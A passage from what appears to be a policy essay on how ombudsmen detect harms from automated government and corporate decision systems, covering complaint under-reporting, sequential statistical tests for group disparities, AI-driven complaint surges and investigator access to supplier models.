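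This was a serious failure, but it can't explain most of the shortage of complaints. If everyone who wanted to complain called 311 and the city lost three-quarters of those calls, the two complaints it received would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, and unclear instructions on DCWP's website may have deterred other people. Even so, if every call had gone through, the city would probably have received only a handful of complaints, because so few applicants knew they had anything to report.

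DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. Cunningham and Witt reasonably conclude that structured reviews can often detect breaches that individual complaints cannot. The Comptroller advised DCWP to find out why people rarely complain and to develop other sources of leads, and DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

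DCWP now has more capacity to do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. However, law firms have an interest in telling employers that enforcement is coming, and the initiatives WilmerHale describes are largely about prices, fees and subscriptions. Hiring tools appear in its list of software that companies should keep track of. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees, which could supply some of the information that complaints have not.

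### Who complains when the harm is visible

People who know they have lost money still differ greatly in how often they complain. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018) compares complaints about nine companies that had faced legal action over consumer fraud with lists of those companies' victims. Raval could make this comparison because he worked as an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission. Most researchers who study complaints have no list of victims, so they cannot tell whether a group that rarely complains is rarely harmed or just doesn't report the harm.

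The number of complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35 to 144. It was at most eight in the five cases where people typically lost about $30 to $110, and at least 28 in the four where they lost roughly $500 or more. The calculation about wrongful refusals assumed that 2% of people who realise they have been harmed reach the ombudsman (20% × 10%). That is 20 per 1,000, which falls between the two groups. Even when victims had lost thousands of dollars, a large majority never complained to any of the organisations in the database.

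Raval did not know anyone's race, so he matched victims and complaints to postal areas. An area's rate of complaints relative to victims fell by 61% as its population went from 0% to 100% Black, and by 43% as it went from 0% to 100% Hispanic. The effect of the Black share of the population was statistically significant in only six of the nine cases, and that of the Hispanic share in only five.

Raw complaint counts can make an area seem well represented even when its victims are less likely to complain. In a separate analysis of millions of complaints, Raval found that heavily Black areas made more complaints per head than others. But in one fraud case involving payday loan applications, mostly Black areas had 2.85 times the national average rate of victims and only 1.42 times the average rate of complaints, so their victims were about half as likely as the average victim to complain.

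Raval also tested whether the gap arises because people in these areas do not know where to complain. If so, it should shrink among people who have lost thousands of dollars and have a strong reason to find out, but it did not. Distrust of government does not explain the gap well either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private organisations, showed a similar pattern. Raval thought lower trust in society generally was a more likely cause. He cited surveys in support, but could not test this directly on the victims. If he is right, advertising a complaints service more widely will not close the gap.

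Expectations may matter too. In a footnote to *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner and his co-authors suggest that better-off consumers report more dissatisfaction because they expect more, not because they buy worse goods. Someone who expects a government office to treat her badly may not regard a wrong refusal as an injury worth mentioning.

### Separating low need from low reporting

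Researchers seldom have a list of victims. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) found a way to measure under-reporting without one when several people can report the same problem. They studied requests to New York City's parks department about street trees and to two Chicago departments about roads and water.

If a neighbourhood sends few reports about fallen trees, it may have few fallen trees or residents who rarely report them. The first report about a tree establishes that the problem exists. After that, the researchers count how many further reports about the same tree arrive before an inspector deals with it, leaving out repeat calls from the same person where they can identify them. This gives the rate at which residents report a problem that is certainly there:

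reporting rate = further reports ÷ time observed after the first report

If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the average wait for the first report is one divided by that rate. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each report 100 fallen trees. In one, a further report about each tree arrives every 10 days on average, and in the other every 30 days. If every fallen tree lies there for 30 days before somebody clears it, residents will report 95% of the trees in the first neighbourhood and 63% in the second:

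share reported = 1 − e^(−reporting rate × days the problem lasts)

The real totals are then about 105 and 158 trees, so the second neighbourhood has about 50% more problems than the first, even though the number of reported trees is the same.

Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after the researchers allowed for how serious each problem was. The estimated average wait for a first report about a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. In New York, people reported faster in areas that were denser, richer, whiter and had more graduates. Delays in the city's response widened the gap. For the most dangerous trees, the median time from the start of a problem to its repair was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens.

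The method works worst for the harms that matter most here because it requires several people to come across the same problem and report it independently. Any passer-by can report a fallen tree, but only the recipient sees a letter refusing a benefit. Liu and colleagues warn that the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in a flat, though they think it could work for software bugs, which many users can report. An ombudsman might therefore treat complaints as reports of a shared fault in an automated system, but would first have to work out which complaints had the same cause. A campaign encouraging people to complain would also break the assumption of independence. Other ways of correcting for uneven reporting need some outside estimate of how many people a system harmed.

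### Telling people that a computer decided

Telling people that a decision was automated is the most direct way to help them recognise a harm and connect it to its cause. In Australia, people may not be able to find out whether an agency automates its decisions at all. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making. Its report, published in January 2026, found that four of them (17%) disclosed that they used it. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it in the information that freedom-of-information law requires them to publish. None of the agencies had published a policy on it.

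An agency may have the authority to automate decisions without using it, so the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose. The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed use for only two of them. It did not ask the agencies, because it wanted to know what a member of the public could discover from fairly simple searches. The OAIC planned to begin consulting in 2026 on guidelines that would expressly tell agencies to publish this information.

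The four agencies that did disclose their use of automation included Services Australia, whose software unlawfully cancelled unemployment benefits, and the health department, which runs the aged-care assessment tool. A general disclosure like this evidently does not help people much when a particular decision is wrong.

Sceptics of notice can add that people rarely read disclosures. *Null Compliance* cites research suggesting that reading every privacy notice a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year, and that notices help only some people in some circumstances. None of the audit reports the students found explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. Notices required by new American laws may also explain too little. Cunningham and Witt report that from October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to tell people a hiring tool's purpose, its trade name and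 the data it uses. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which would have helped rejected applicants far more than a trade name. Illinois has made it a civil rights violation not to tell employees that AI is being used, but by June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

Most of this supports sending better notices. A letter that arrives with the decision and states which facts the system relied on lets the person check them. If Home Affairs had sent Mr D the record entry that triggered his visa cancellation, his lawyer could have spotted the missing reason immediately. In the calculation about 10,000 wrong refusals, raising the share who realise from 1% to 10% would raise the number of cases reaching the ombudsman from two to 20. Others, such as journalists and advocacy groups, can also use general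 notices to decide which systems to test.

But even a good letter about a decision can't show the recipient a disparity between groups, and no letter can come with an advert that a website never showed them.

### Complaints by groups

An organisation can complain about a harm that none of its victims could detect. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, tested Facebook's job adverts by paying to show real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with neutral wording and pictures, according to a lawyer for one of the organisations that later complained. The lawyer was interviewed in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* ("Discrimination in Meta's job advert algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands"). Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. KVIA, an American broadcaster,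 reports that Global Witness found similar patterns in six countries, and that its work led to four complaints by a Dutch and a French organisation.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, ruled against Meta because the company had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The complainants had no access to the algorithm and could see only who had received the adverts, but once they had demonstrated a pattern, Meta had to explain it.

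France's Défenseur des droits, an ombudsman that also handles discrimination, reached a similar conclusion that October. It found that Facebook's system indirectly discriminated by treating users differently because of their gender, as HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reported. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

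A woman who was not shown an advert for a mechanic's job could not have brought this complaint, because she had no way of knowing that the advert existed. The campaigners identified the harm and who was responsible for it by testing a system in use, so the case is as much a success for outside inspection as for complaints.

Groups choose cases that suit their own priorities, and only some can afford to run experiments. An ombudsman who relied on them might hear a lot about famous companies and very little about a state's licensing software. Anyone can test Facebook by buying an advert, but a charity that tested a benefits agency by sending it invented claims might be committing an offence. However, a group does not have to prove its case before it complains. If it reports a suspicious pattern among its own clients, the ombudsman can require the agency to produce the rest of the records. Groups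 that work with people who seldom complain may also reduce the inequality in reporting, which a better complaint form would not do.

A super-complaint gives such groups a stronger right to an answer. An approved organisation complains about a practice that affects many people, and the regulator must respond by a deadline. Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, for example, approved consumer bodies can make super-complaints about markets, and the competition regulator has 90 days to say what it will do. Ministers decide which organisations qualify and may leave out the most troublesome, but an independent body could approve them instead. Meeting the deadline can also draw staff away from individual complaints, though the extra work is limited because the regulator may decline to act as long as it gives reasons.

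A deadline would not have helped in every case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, opened his investigation of the benefit cancellations 60 days after the Australian Council of Social Service complained. A super-complaint would be more useful to a group whose warnings an overseer had ignored, because the overseer would have to explain its refusal publicly.

### Checking without a complaint

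An own-initiative investigation doesn't require anyone to notice the harm, but the investigator has to choose where to look. If staff choose what to investigate mainly from complaint trends, they will miss the harms that complainants miss. Liu and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to the areas where residents report least, and the parks department was considering this. An ombudsman could similarly examine systems that make many decisions about people but attract surprisingly few complaints. The ombudsman would need a list of those systems, which is another reason for agencies to disclose them.

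Suppose the 10,000 people wrongly refused were among 100,000 refusals. A random sample of 100 files would contain about ten of the wrong ones, but only two complaints would arrive if only 1% of the people wrongly refused realised the mistake. Checking files also avoids a problem with surveys. Felstiner and colleagues point out that asking people about their symptoms may change whether they think they are ill, whereas a researcher can identify home buyers with unfair loans by reading the loan documents.

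The reviewers have to be able to recognise faults. New York's DCWP, for example, checked companies without waiting for complaints but overlooked nearly everything the Comptroller's staff found. According to DLA Piper, it had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. Better procedures would probably have helped a good deal, but to check a tool that ranks applicants, reviewers would need results for whole groups as well as individual files.

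Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults like the one in Mr D's case, which complaints are more likely to expose. Sampling is therefore most useful to ombudsmen where a harm is common but hidden. If a harm is both rare and hidden, complainants and inspectors will probably miss it, unless somebody inside the agency happens to find it.

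## Finding a pattern in individual complaints

If an agency's software wrongly refuses older applicants more often than younger ones, an ombudsman might receive several hundred complaints about refusals, none of which mentions age. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test that can detect this kind of disparity while complaints are still arriving. The test relies on an assumption about how readily different groups complain. AI chatbots may make that assumption less safe, because they make complaining much easier for people who use them.

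### From shares of complaints to rates of harm

The test compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone subject to the system. If people over 60 make up 10% of claimants but 25% of complainants, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The ombudsman picks a threshold, β, and checks after each new complaint whether there is enough evidence that the true factor is above β.

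A high figure could mean that the system harms the group more, or only that the group complains more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports of harm divided by the number of actual harms. If a system harms 1,000 people and 200 reports come in, the ratio is 0.2. Mistaken reports also count, so a group that often complains about correct decisions will have a high ratio.

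For any group, then,

reports per person = harms per person × report-to-incidence ratio

The same equation holds for the whole population. A group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reports per person divided by the average, so dividing the group's equation by the population's gives

over-representation = relative risk × (group's ratio ÷ average ratio)

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average and its over-representation is at least β, its relative risk must be at least β ÷ b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the system harms members of the group at least 40% more often than average.

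The ombudsman cannot calculate b from complaints alone, because it depends on harms that nobody reported. The ombudsman has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence, and a bad assumption can make the result wrong. Suppose a group makes up 10% of claimants and suffers no extra harm, but complains three times as readily as everyone else. It will supply 25% of complaints, which gives the same figures as for the over-60s above. Gaps this large do occur. Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods reported the same kinds of problem three times as fast as others.

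### A worked example

Suppose an ombudsman monitors 12 groups of benefit claimants, sets β at 1.5, and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them. One group makes up 10% of claimants and, in the long run, 25% of complainants.

A group exactly at the threshold would supply 15% of complaints, or 45 of the first 300. A statistician who tested this one group once, after 300 complaints, would need about 56 from the group to conclude that its true share was above 15%. But the ombudsman wants to watch all 12 groups and check after every complaint, which makes a misleading total more likely to occur by chance. The test therefore requires more complaints from the group.

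The simplest version is called the asymptotic sequential Z-test. Let t be the number of complaints so far, k the number of groups, α the error level, and q the group's share of claimants multiplied by β. The alarm sounds when the number of complaints from the group reaches

tq + √(q(1 − q)) × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

The first part is the number of complaints expected from a group at the threshold, and the second is a margin for chance. After 300 complaints, the two parts are 45 and 28.3, so the group needs about 73 complaints.

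| Complaints received | Needed from the group | Expected from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.1 | 25 |
| 200 | 53.0 | 50 |
| 300 | 73.3 | 75 |
| 400 | 92.8 | 100 |

The group's expected total exceeds the number needed at about the 267th complaint, but the actual total can get there much earlier or later. There is roughly a one in three chance that it is already high enough at the 200th complaint, and a one in five chance that it is still too low at the 400th.

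The alarm shows only that the group's over-representation is above 1.5, even though the true figure is 2.5. If b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.2. The ombudsman can then rerun the test on the same complaints with a higher β without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Monitoring more groups delays an alarm only slightly. If the ombudsman monitored one group instead of 12, the expected total would be high enough at about the 199th complaint. The size of the group matters far more. A group that makes up 2% of claimants and 5% of complainants is also over-represented by a factor of 2.5, but the ombudsman would need about 1,600 complaints to detect it. Small minorities could therefore wait years for an alarm.

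Dai and colleagues also tried two stricter versions, because the asymptotic test's error rate is only approximate until many complaints have arrived. The finite-sample Z-test replaces √(q(1 − q)) with its largest possible value, 0.5, which would delay the alarm in this example to about the 530th complaint. The other version tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that the next complaint will come from the group, at odds that give him no profit on average if the group is at or below the threshold. He is unlikely to get rich unless the group is above it. With 12 groups and an error level of 5%, the alarm sounds when he has multiplied his stake by 240 (12 ÷ 0.05).

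### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues ran all three versions on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the US vaccine safety system received them in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and used an error level of 10% and a β of 2. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

| Version of the test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
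|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The boys came later at least partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May.

The researchers chose β = 2 by a slightly different argument. They wanted to know whether the vaccines were causing any myocarditis in a group, and they assumed that no group makes mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. On that assumption, mistakes alone cannot push a group's over-representation above 2. The result for young men did not depend much on this choice. Even with β = 3, the slowest version flagged them by 20 April, after 111 reports.

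This is an impressive result, but the researchers already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to suspect it. Doctors' published case studies could have prompted that suspicion. An ombudsman who has not yet thought of sorting complaints by type of refusal would not get the same head start.

### Refused mortgages

The mortgage study was harder. Two journalists had found racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have exposed these disparities, using data from three of the largest lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning small debts compared with income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and again set the error level at 10%.

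No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances complained 90% of the time and struggling ones 10% of the time. In the second, every refused applicant complained. The third reversed the rates in the first, so most complaints came from people with weaker finances. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting test first raised an alarm.

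| β | Healthier applicants complain more | Everyone refused complains | Weaker applicants complain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups that the betting test flagged first really were harmed more often, on average at 1.65 to 1.98 times the rate of the whole population, depending on the settings. But each increase of 0.2 in β made the wait about two to four times as long. The researchers therefore advise starting with a low β and raising it later.

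The asymptotic test was quicker but less reliable. With β = 1.6 and weaker applicants complaining more, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The formula did not rule out flagging a group that suffered less harm than average, because under that pattern of complaining one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, and 1.6 ÷ 2.7 is about 0.6.

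The simulated applicants were also far more likely to complain than most real people. If only 2% of refused applicants complained, a lender would have to refuse about 32,000 people for 638 to complain.

### What an ombudsman would need

Few ombudsmen receive enough complaints about one system to reveal a pattern. Complaints about Revenue NSW's orders to banks peaked at about 220 a year, so the 267 complaints in the worked example would have taken more than a year to arrive. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Australia's aged-care tool is a better candidate, because people were requesting about 141 reviews a month and the Ombudsman could ask the health department for the records.

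The ombudsman must also know what share of the people subject to the system belongs to each group, and usually has to get these figures from the agency. The shares must be current because, as the vaccine data show, a group can become eligible overnight. Even the American government's vaccination figures did not break down coverage by age and sex together, so Dai and colleagues had to estimate the combined shares by multiplying the separate ones.

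The complaints must also record who is complaining. The vaccine reports left out race and ethnicity, so the researchers could not test for differences between racial groups. People gave their age in only about 10% of the complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). If older people are more willing to state their age, they will appear to make a larger share of complaints than they do.

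Finally, no group may over-report by more than b. Under-reporting does not cause false alarms about the group that stays quiet, but it can hide real harm. In Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, for example, First Nations people were 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service. With the settings from the worked example, the expected total would reach the alarm level after about 76 complaints if all victims were equally likely to complain. If First Nations victims had been half as likely to complain as the others, it would take about 1,150 complaints, which is more than the 964 people affected. Raval's comparison of fraud victims with complainants suggests that a gap of that size in complaint rates would not be unusual.

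### Harms with no disparity

Some harms affect every group equally. If a debt-recovery system overcharges 20% of the people in every group, and all groups complain equally readily, each group's share of the complaints will match its share of the population, and the test will detect nothing however many complaints arrive. The test would also have missed the error in Mr D's case, because a fault that affects a handful of people with nothing else in common leaves no pattern.

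An alarm does not establish the cause of a disparity either. In the Australian benefit cancellations, the disparity probably arose before the software acted. An alarm would have been a good reason to look at the earlier stages, but it could not have shown which stage was responsible.

If a harm is spread evenly across groups, an ombudsman could compare the total number of complaints with the usual number. According to Dai and colleagues' later proposal for aggregated reporting, vaccine officials do something similar when they look for side effects that people report more often than a baseline rate. The comparison makes sense only if people's readiness to complain stays roughly constant, and it probably has not since 2022.

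### More complaints, many of them misdirected

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. In a news release, the office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help with the EU administration, but it has not published an estimate of how large that part is. Nothing suggests that the conduct of EU institutions worsened by a similar amount.

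Complaints within the office's remit rose from 875 to 1,241, so some people with relevant complaints probably found an ombudsman they would otherwise have missed. But 860 of the 1,226 extra complaints fell outside its remit, often because they had nothing to do with the EU administration. The office opened 77 more inquiries than in 2024, or one for every 16 extra complaints, compared with one for every five or six complaints in 2024.

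Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the complainant had not first approached the institution concerned. In earlier years, staff would simply have told them to contact it first. Now the institution named in the complaint is often not responsible for the matter. Other complainants reject an institution's explanation that it is not responsible, and the Ombudsman's staff work through the arguments before finding that the institution was right.

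In October 2025 the office stopped registering emailed complaints and began directing senders to an online form, which guides them through what a complaint must contain. The share of complaints outside its remit fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. The office calls the change decisive, though some of the fall must come from no longer counting misdirected emails. It is unclear how many people with valid complaints gave up when they were told to use the form.

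New Zealand's ombudsman issued guidance on complaints written with AI in October 2026. *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026) reports that investigators are seeing more complaints that appear to come from AI. The office acknowledges that AI helps people who struggle to express a concern, but finds that it can also make a complaint too complicated, focus it on minor details and add irrelevant or false information, so the complaint takes longer to investigate. It asks people to state who and what they are complaining about and what outcome they want. Ireland's data protection regulator similarly wants people to "submit something short and to the point", according to Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026).

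### A fivefold rise in Washington

The largest reported increase is at the CFPB, where complaints grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, according to Сизов (2026) in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* ("AI agents are swamping public services with their requests"). Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 to just over 7,000 in the same period.

The bureau's own figures are consistent with this. The CFPB counted about 994,000 complaints in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The bureau does not repeat the 2022 total in its latest report, but it says there that the number has risen every year, so the 2022 total must lie between the 2021 and 2023 figures. Complaints therefore increased between fourfold and just under sevenfold from 2022 to 2025.

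AI cannot be the whole explanation, because complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Complaints about credit reports account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2019, based on the 2019 figure in Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus blame AI bots and credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records and use the complaints portal to dispute accurate but unflattering entries. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* also points to a scam that spread on TikTok, and quotes a data analyst who thinks that many legitimate complaints are mixed in with the fraudulent ones.

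The companies' own reports of abuse warrant some caution. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, but a single credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. That bureau may be better than its competitors at detecting fraud, or it may allege fraud more readily.

*Agentic flooding* is a new name for surges like these. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Ten of the cases involved complaints to regulators, and half of all the cases showed a rise in both the number and complexity of requests. The paper included a case only if an official or another outside party had publicly attributed the surge to AI, so the collection shows that many agencies believe AI is responsible. It cannot show what share of the extra requests AI caused, and according to Сизов, the paper does not claim that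 it can.

### When only some people use a chatbot

The test for disparities compares shares, so a general rise in complaints does not harm it. If chatbots doubled every group's complaints, the shares would stay the same and alarms would come sooner. The test becomes less reliable when one group uses chatbots more than another.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints to the CFPB came from AI. The share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 17.7% by August 2024. It was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. Among states, it ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, although some of that spread is probably noise from states with few complaints.

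These differences alone would not have invalidated the test in 2024. Even on the extreme assumption that nobody who used AI would have complained without it, complaints from Arkansas would have grown only about 16% more than the national average, which is within the 25% allowance in the first example.

But the data end in September 2024, and complaints to the CFPB doubled the following year. Comparing places also hides differences between the people who live there, such as age. Suppose that 60% of claimants under 30 use a chatbot, compared with 20% of all claimants, and that using one makes someone three times as likely to complain. The under-30s' report-to-incidence ratio would then be about 1.57 times the average (2.2 ÷ 1.4). An ombudsman who used β = 1.75 and assumed b = 1.25 would announce a relative risk of at least 1.4, when the complaints supported only 1.11. If a chatbot made people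 five times as likely to complain, the complaints would support only 0.93, and the alarm would be no evidence of extra harm.

For groups that rarely use chatbots, complaints instead understate the risk. If only 5% of claimants over 75 used one, with the threefold effect, a true relative risk of 1.8 would show up as an over-representation of about 1.4. With β at 1.5, the ombudsman would probably never get an alert about this group.

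Chatbots could also make reporting more equal. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). If chatbot users would otherwise have stayed silent, b moves closer to 1 and the test becomes more reliable. But the finding describes areas, not individuals, so the people using AI in areas with fewer graduates might be the best-educated residents.

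An ombudsman could ask complainants whether they had used AI and run the test separately on those who had not. If a group were still over-represented among them, its use of chatbots would be a less likely explanation. Staff should count people instead of submissions, since one person with a chatbot can now file dozens. They should also be careful about grouping complaints by their wording. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae showing that AI-assisted complaints differ measurably in language from others, so complaints might be similar only because the same chatbot helped write them.

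An error in b does limited damage if the ombudsman uses the alarm only to decide which records to demand. A false alarm then makes some extra work for the agency, and a sample of its files will show whether the disparity is real. Publishing the alarm as a finding of discrimination would be much worse.

### Access and the investigators' time

Misdirected complaints may be less of a burden than long, inaccurate complaints about matters within an ombudsman's remit, because somebody has to check each claim in the long ones before rejecting it. If each of the European Ombudsman's 860 extra misdirected complaints took two hours to read, they would occupy about one employee for a year, in an office with 75 permanent posts. The European Ombudsman is testing AI for tasks such as summarising large documents, but does not use it to judge whether complaints are admissible or to decide which to handle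 first.

The CFPB has tried to reduce the number of complaints. Since 4 February 2026, it has warned people on its website not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit reporting company. It also makes them agree to statements about their eligibility, which NCLC (2026), a consumer law centre, calls onerous and legally dubious. The centre fears these hurdles make it harder for people with real problems to get help. In June the bureau announced stronger identity checks, arguing that the volume of complaints had made the data a less useful guide to people's experiences (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026).

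Identity checks should stop some of the bots, but they may also deter people who distrust the government or lack the right documents. Such people are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups, so anyone looking for disparities should treat complaints from before and after the changes as two separate series. Outsiders may struggle to do even that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the CFPB had not answered its questions about how the bureau maintains and analyses the data in the new system, Bracken (2026) reported on 4 December in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*. The bureau's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

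A short form seems a better way to control the burden than a legal warning. It could ask which decision the complaint is about, when the person received it and whether they have contacted the agency, and then invite them to give their age and postcode. The ombudsman could use the answers to redirect many complaints meant for other bodies before anyone read them, and the answers would provide most of the data the test needs. Each extra question will put some people off, so the ombudsman should check who abandons the form halfway.

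## Access to the system, and AI run by private companies

An ombudsman can use a pattern in complaints to decide which records to demand, but those records may not be enough to judge an AI system. They were enough in Mr D's case because the software followed written rules and Home Affairs ran it. When a private company has built the system, investigators may need information that the company regards as a trade secret. If the company also runs the system, investigators have to persuade the company, rather than a government department, to change it.

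### What an investigator needs to see

To judge whether a system treated someone properly, an investigator needs to know how it works and what happened in that person's case. It also helps to rerun the case and to have staff who can interpret the result. All of this is harder with a learned model.

| What the investigator needs | Fixed rules run by an agency | A learned model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
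| An account of how the system works | The rules, and the law behind each one | The purpose of the model, the data that trained it, and its error rates for different groups |
| A record of the decision | The facts entered and the rule they triggered | The facts entered, the version of the model, the score, the threshold, and what the official saw |
| A way to rerun the case | Pen and paper may be enough | The same version of the model, usually on the supplier's computers |
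| Someone to interpret the result | A lawyer or experienced caseworker | A statistician or engineer as well |

Rerunning a case is the most direct way to find out whether an error mattered. Suppose a model flags benefit claims for a fraud check when they score above 0.70, and one woman's claim scored 0.73 after somebody entered a month's wages twice. The investigator corrects the wages and runs the case again. If the score falls to 0.61, the error caused the flag.

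This works only with the version of the model that originally scored her. If the supplier has since updated the model, the new version might give even the uncorrected file 0.66. The investigator would learn that the current model wouldn't flag her, but not why the old one did.

An investigator who suspects discrimination can also take 1,000 old cases, change only the nationality in each, and see whether the scores change. If they do, the model is using nationality, but even if they don't, it may be using something closely related, such as postcode, so the investigator would need to compare error rates between groups. That requires knowing which of the 1,000 decisions were right, and it's possible that neither the supplier nor the agency has checked. The same problem arises with tools that use fixed rules, such as Australia's aged-care tool, whose accuracy the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not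 test.

### When a supplier owns the model

An agency that buys a model may receive only its outputs. The supplier keeps the model and may refuse to explain how it works, because a competitor could then copy it. An ombudsman can demand any documents the agency has, but the agency can't hand over what it never received. Some ombudsmen can demand documents from any person, which might include the supplier, but a company on another continent may feel little pressure to reply.

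Access to the system is easiest to secure before the agency signs the contract, when it can require the supplier to keep old versions, log every decision and let an official investigator run test cases. If an agency has signed without these terms, the ombudsman can still find that it was unreasonable to rely on a decision that nobody in the agency could explain. That is a fairly strong finding, and the ombudsman can make it without access to the model.

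Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a model from the public than from an investigator, who can examine it in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the credit firm believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

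This lets the investigator proceed despite the company's objection, but the complainant and the public may still learn very little. A public body that holds a company's documents can keep them as secret as the company would, as the European Commission did with X's risk report.

Systems that generate text create a further difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an agency uses one to summarise a claimant's file, and the system leaves out a medical condition in 30% of its attempts at that file. An investigator who reruns the case once has a 70% chance of getting a good summary and concluding that the claimant was mistaken. Ten reruns have a 97% chance of showing the omission at least once. The agency should keep the summary that its official read, because it may be impossible to reproduce.

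Few ombudsman offices could do all this testing themselves, and hiring a permanent team of engineers for a handful of cases a year would be wasteful. Sharing specialists with a regulator seems more sensible, and EU law now provides for a version of this.

### A student whose face the software did not find

A Dutch case shows how much an oversight body can do without examining the software. Robin Pocornie was a bioinformatics master's student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam during the pandemic, when the university held most exams online. Students had to install Proctorio, an anti-cheating program, and pass several checks before they could see the questions. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reported that one check used the webcam. The program had trouble finding Pocornie's face, and she suspected her dark skin was the reason.

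She complained about the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding. In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim ruling in her favour. According to Erasmus Magazine, it relied on research showing that facial recognition generally works less well on people with darker skin. Privacy Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* ("First time a suspicion of algorithmic discrimination is successfully substantiated") explains that this was enough to establish a suspicion of discrimination, and that the university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

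Shifting the burden of proof partly made up for the complainant's lack of access, as it did in the complaint about Facebook's job adverts. The university had to answer for software that an outside company had written, so the next university to buy such software has a reason to ask for test results first.
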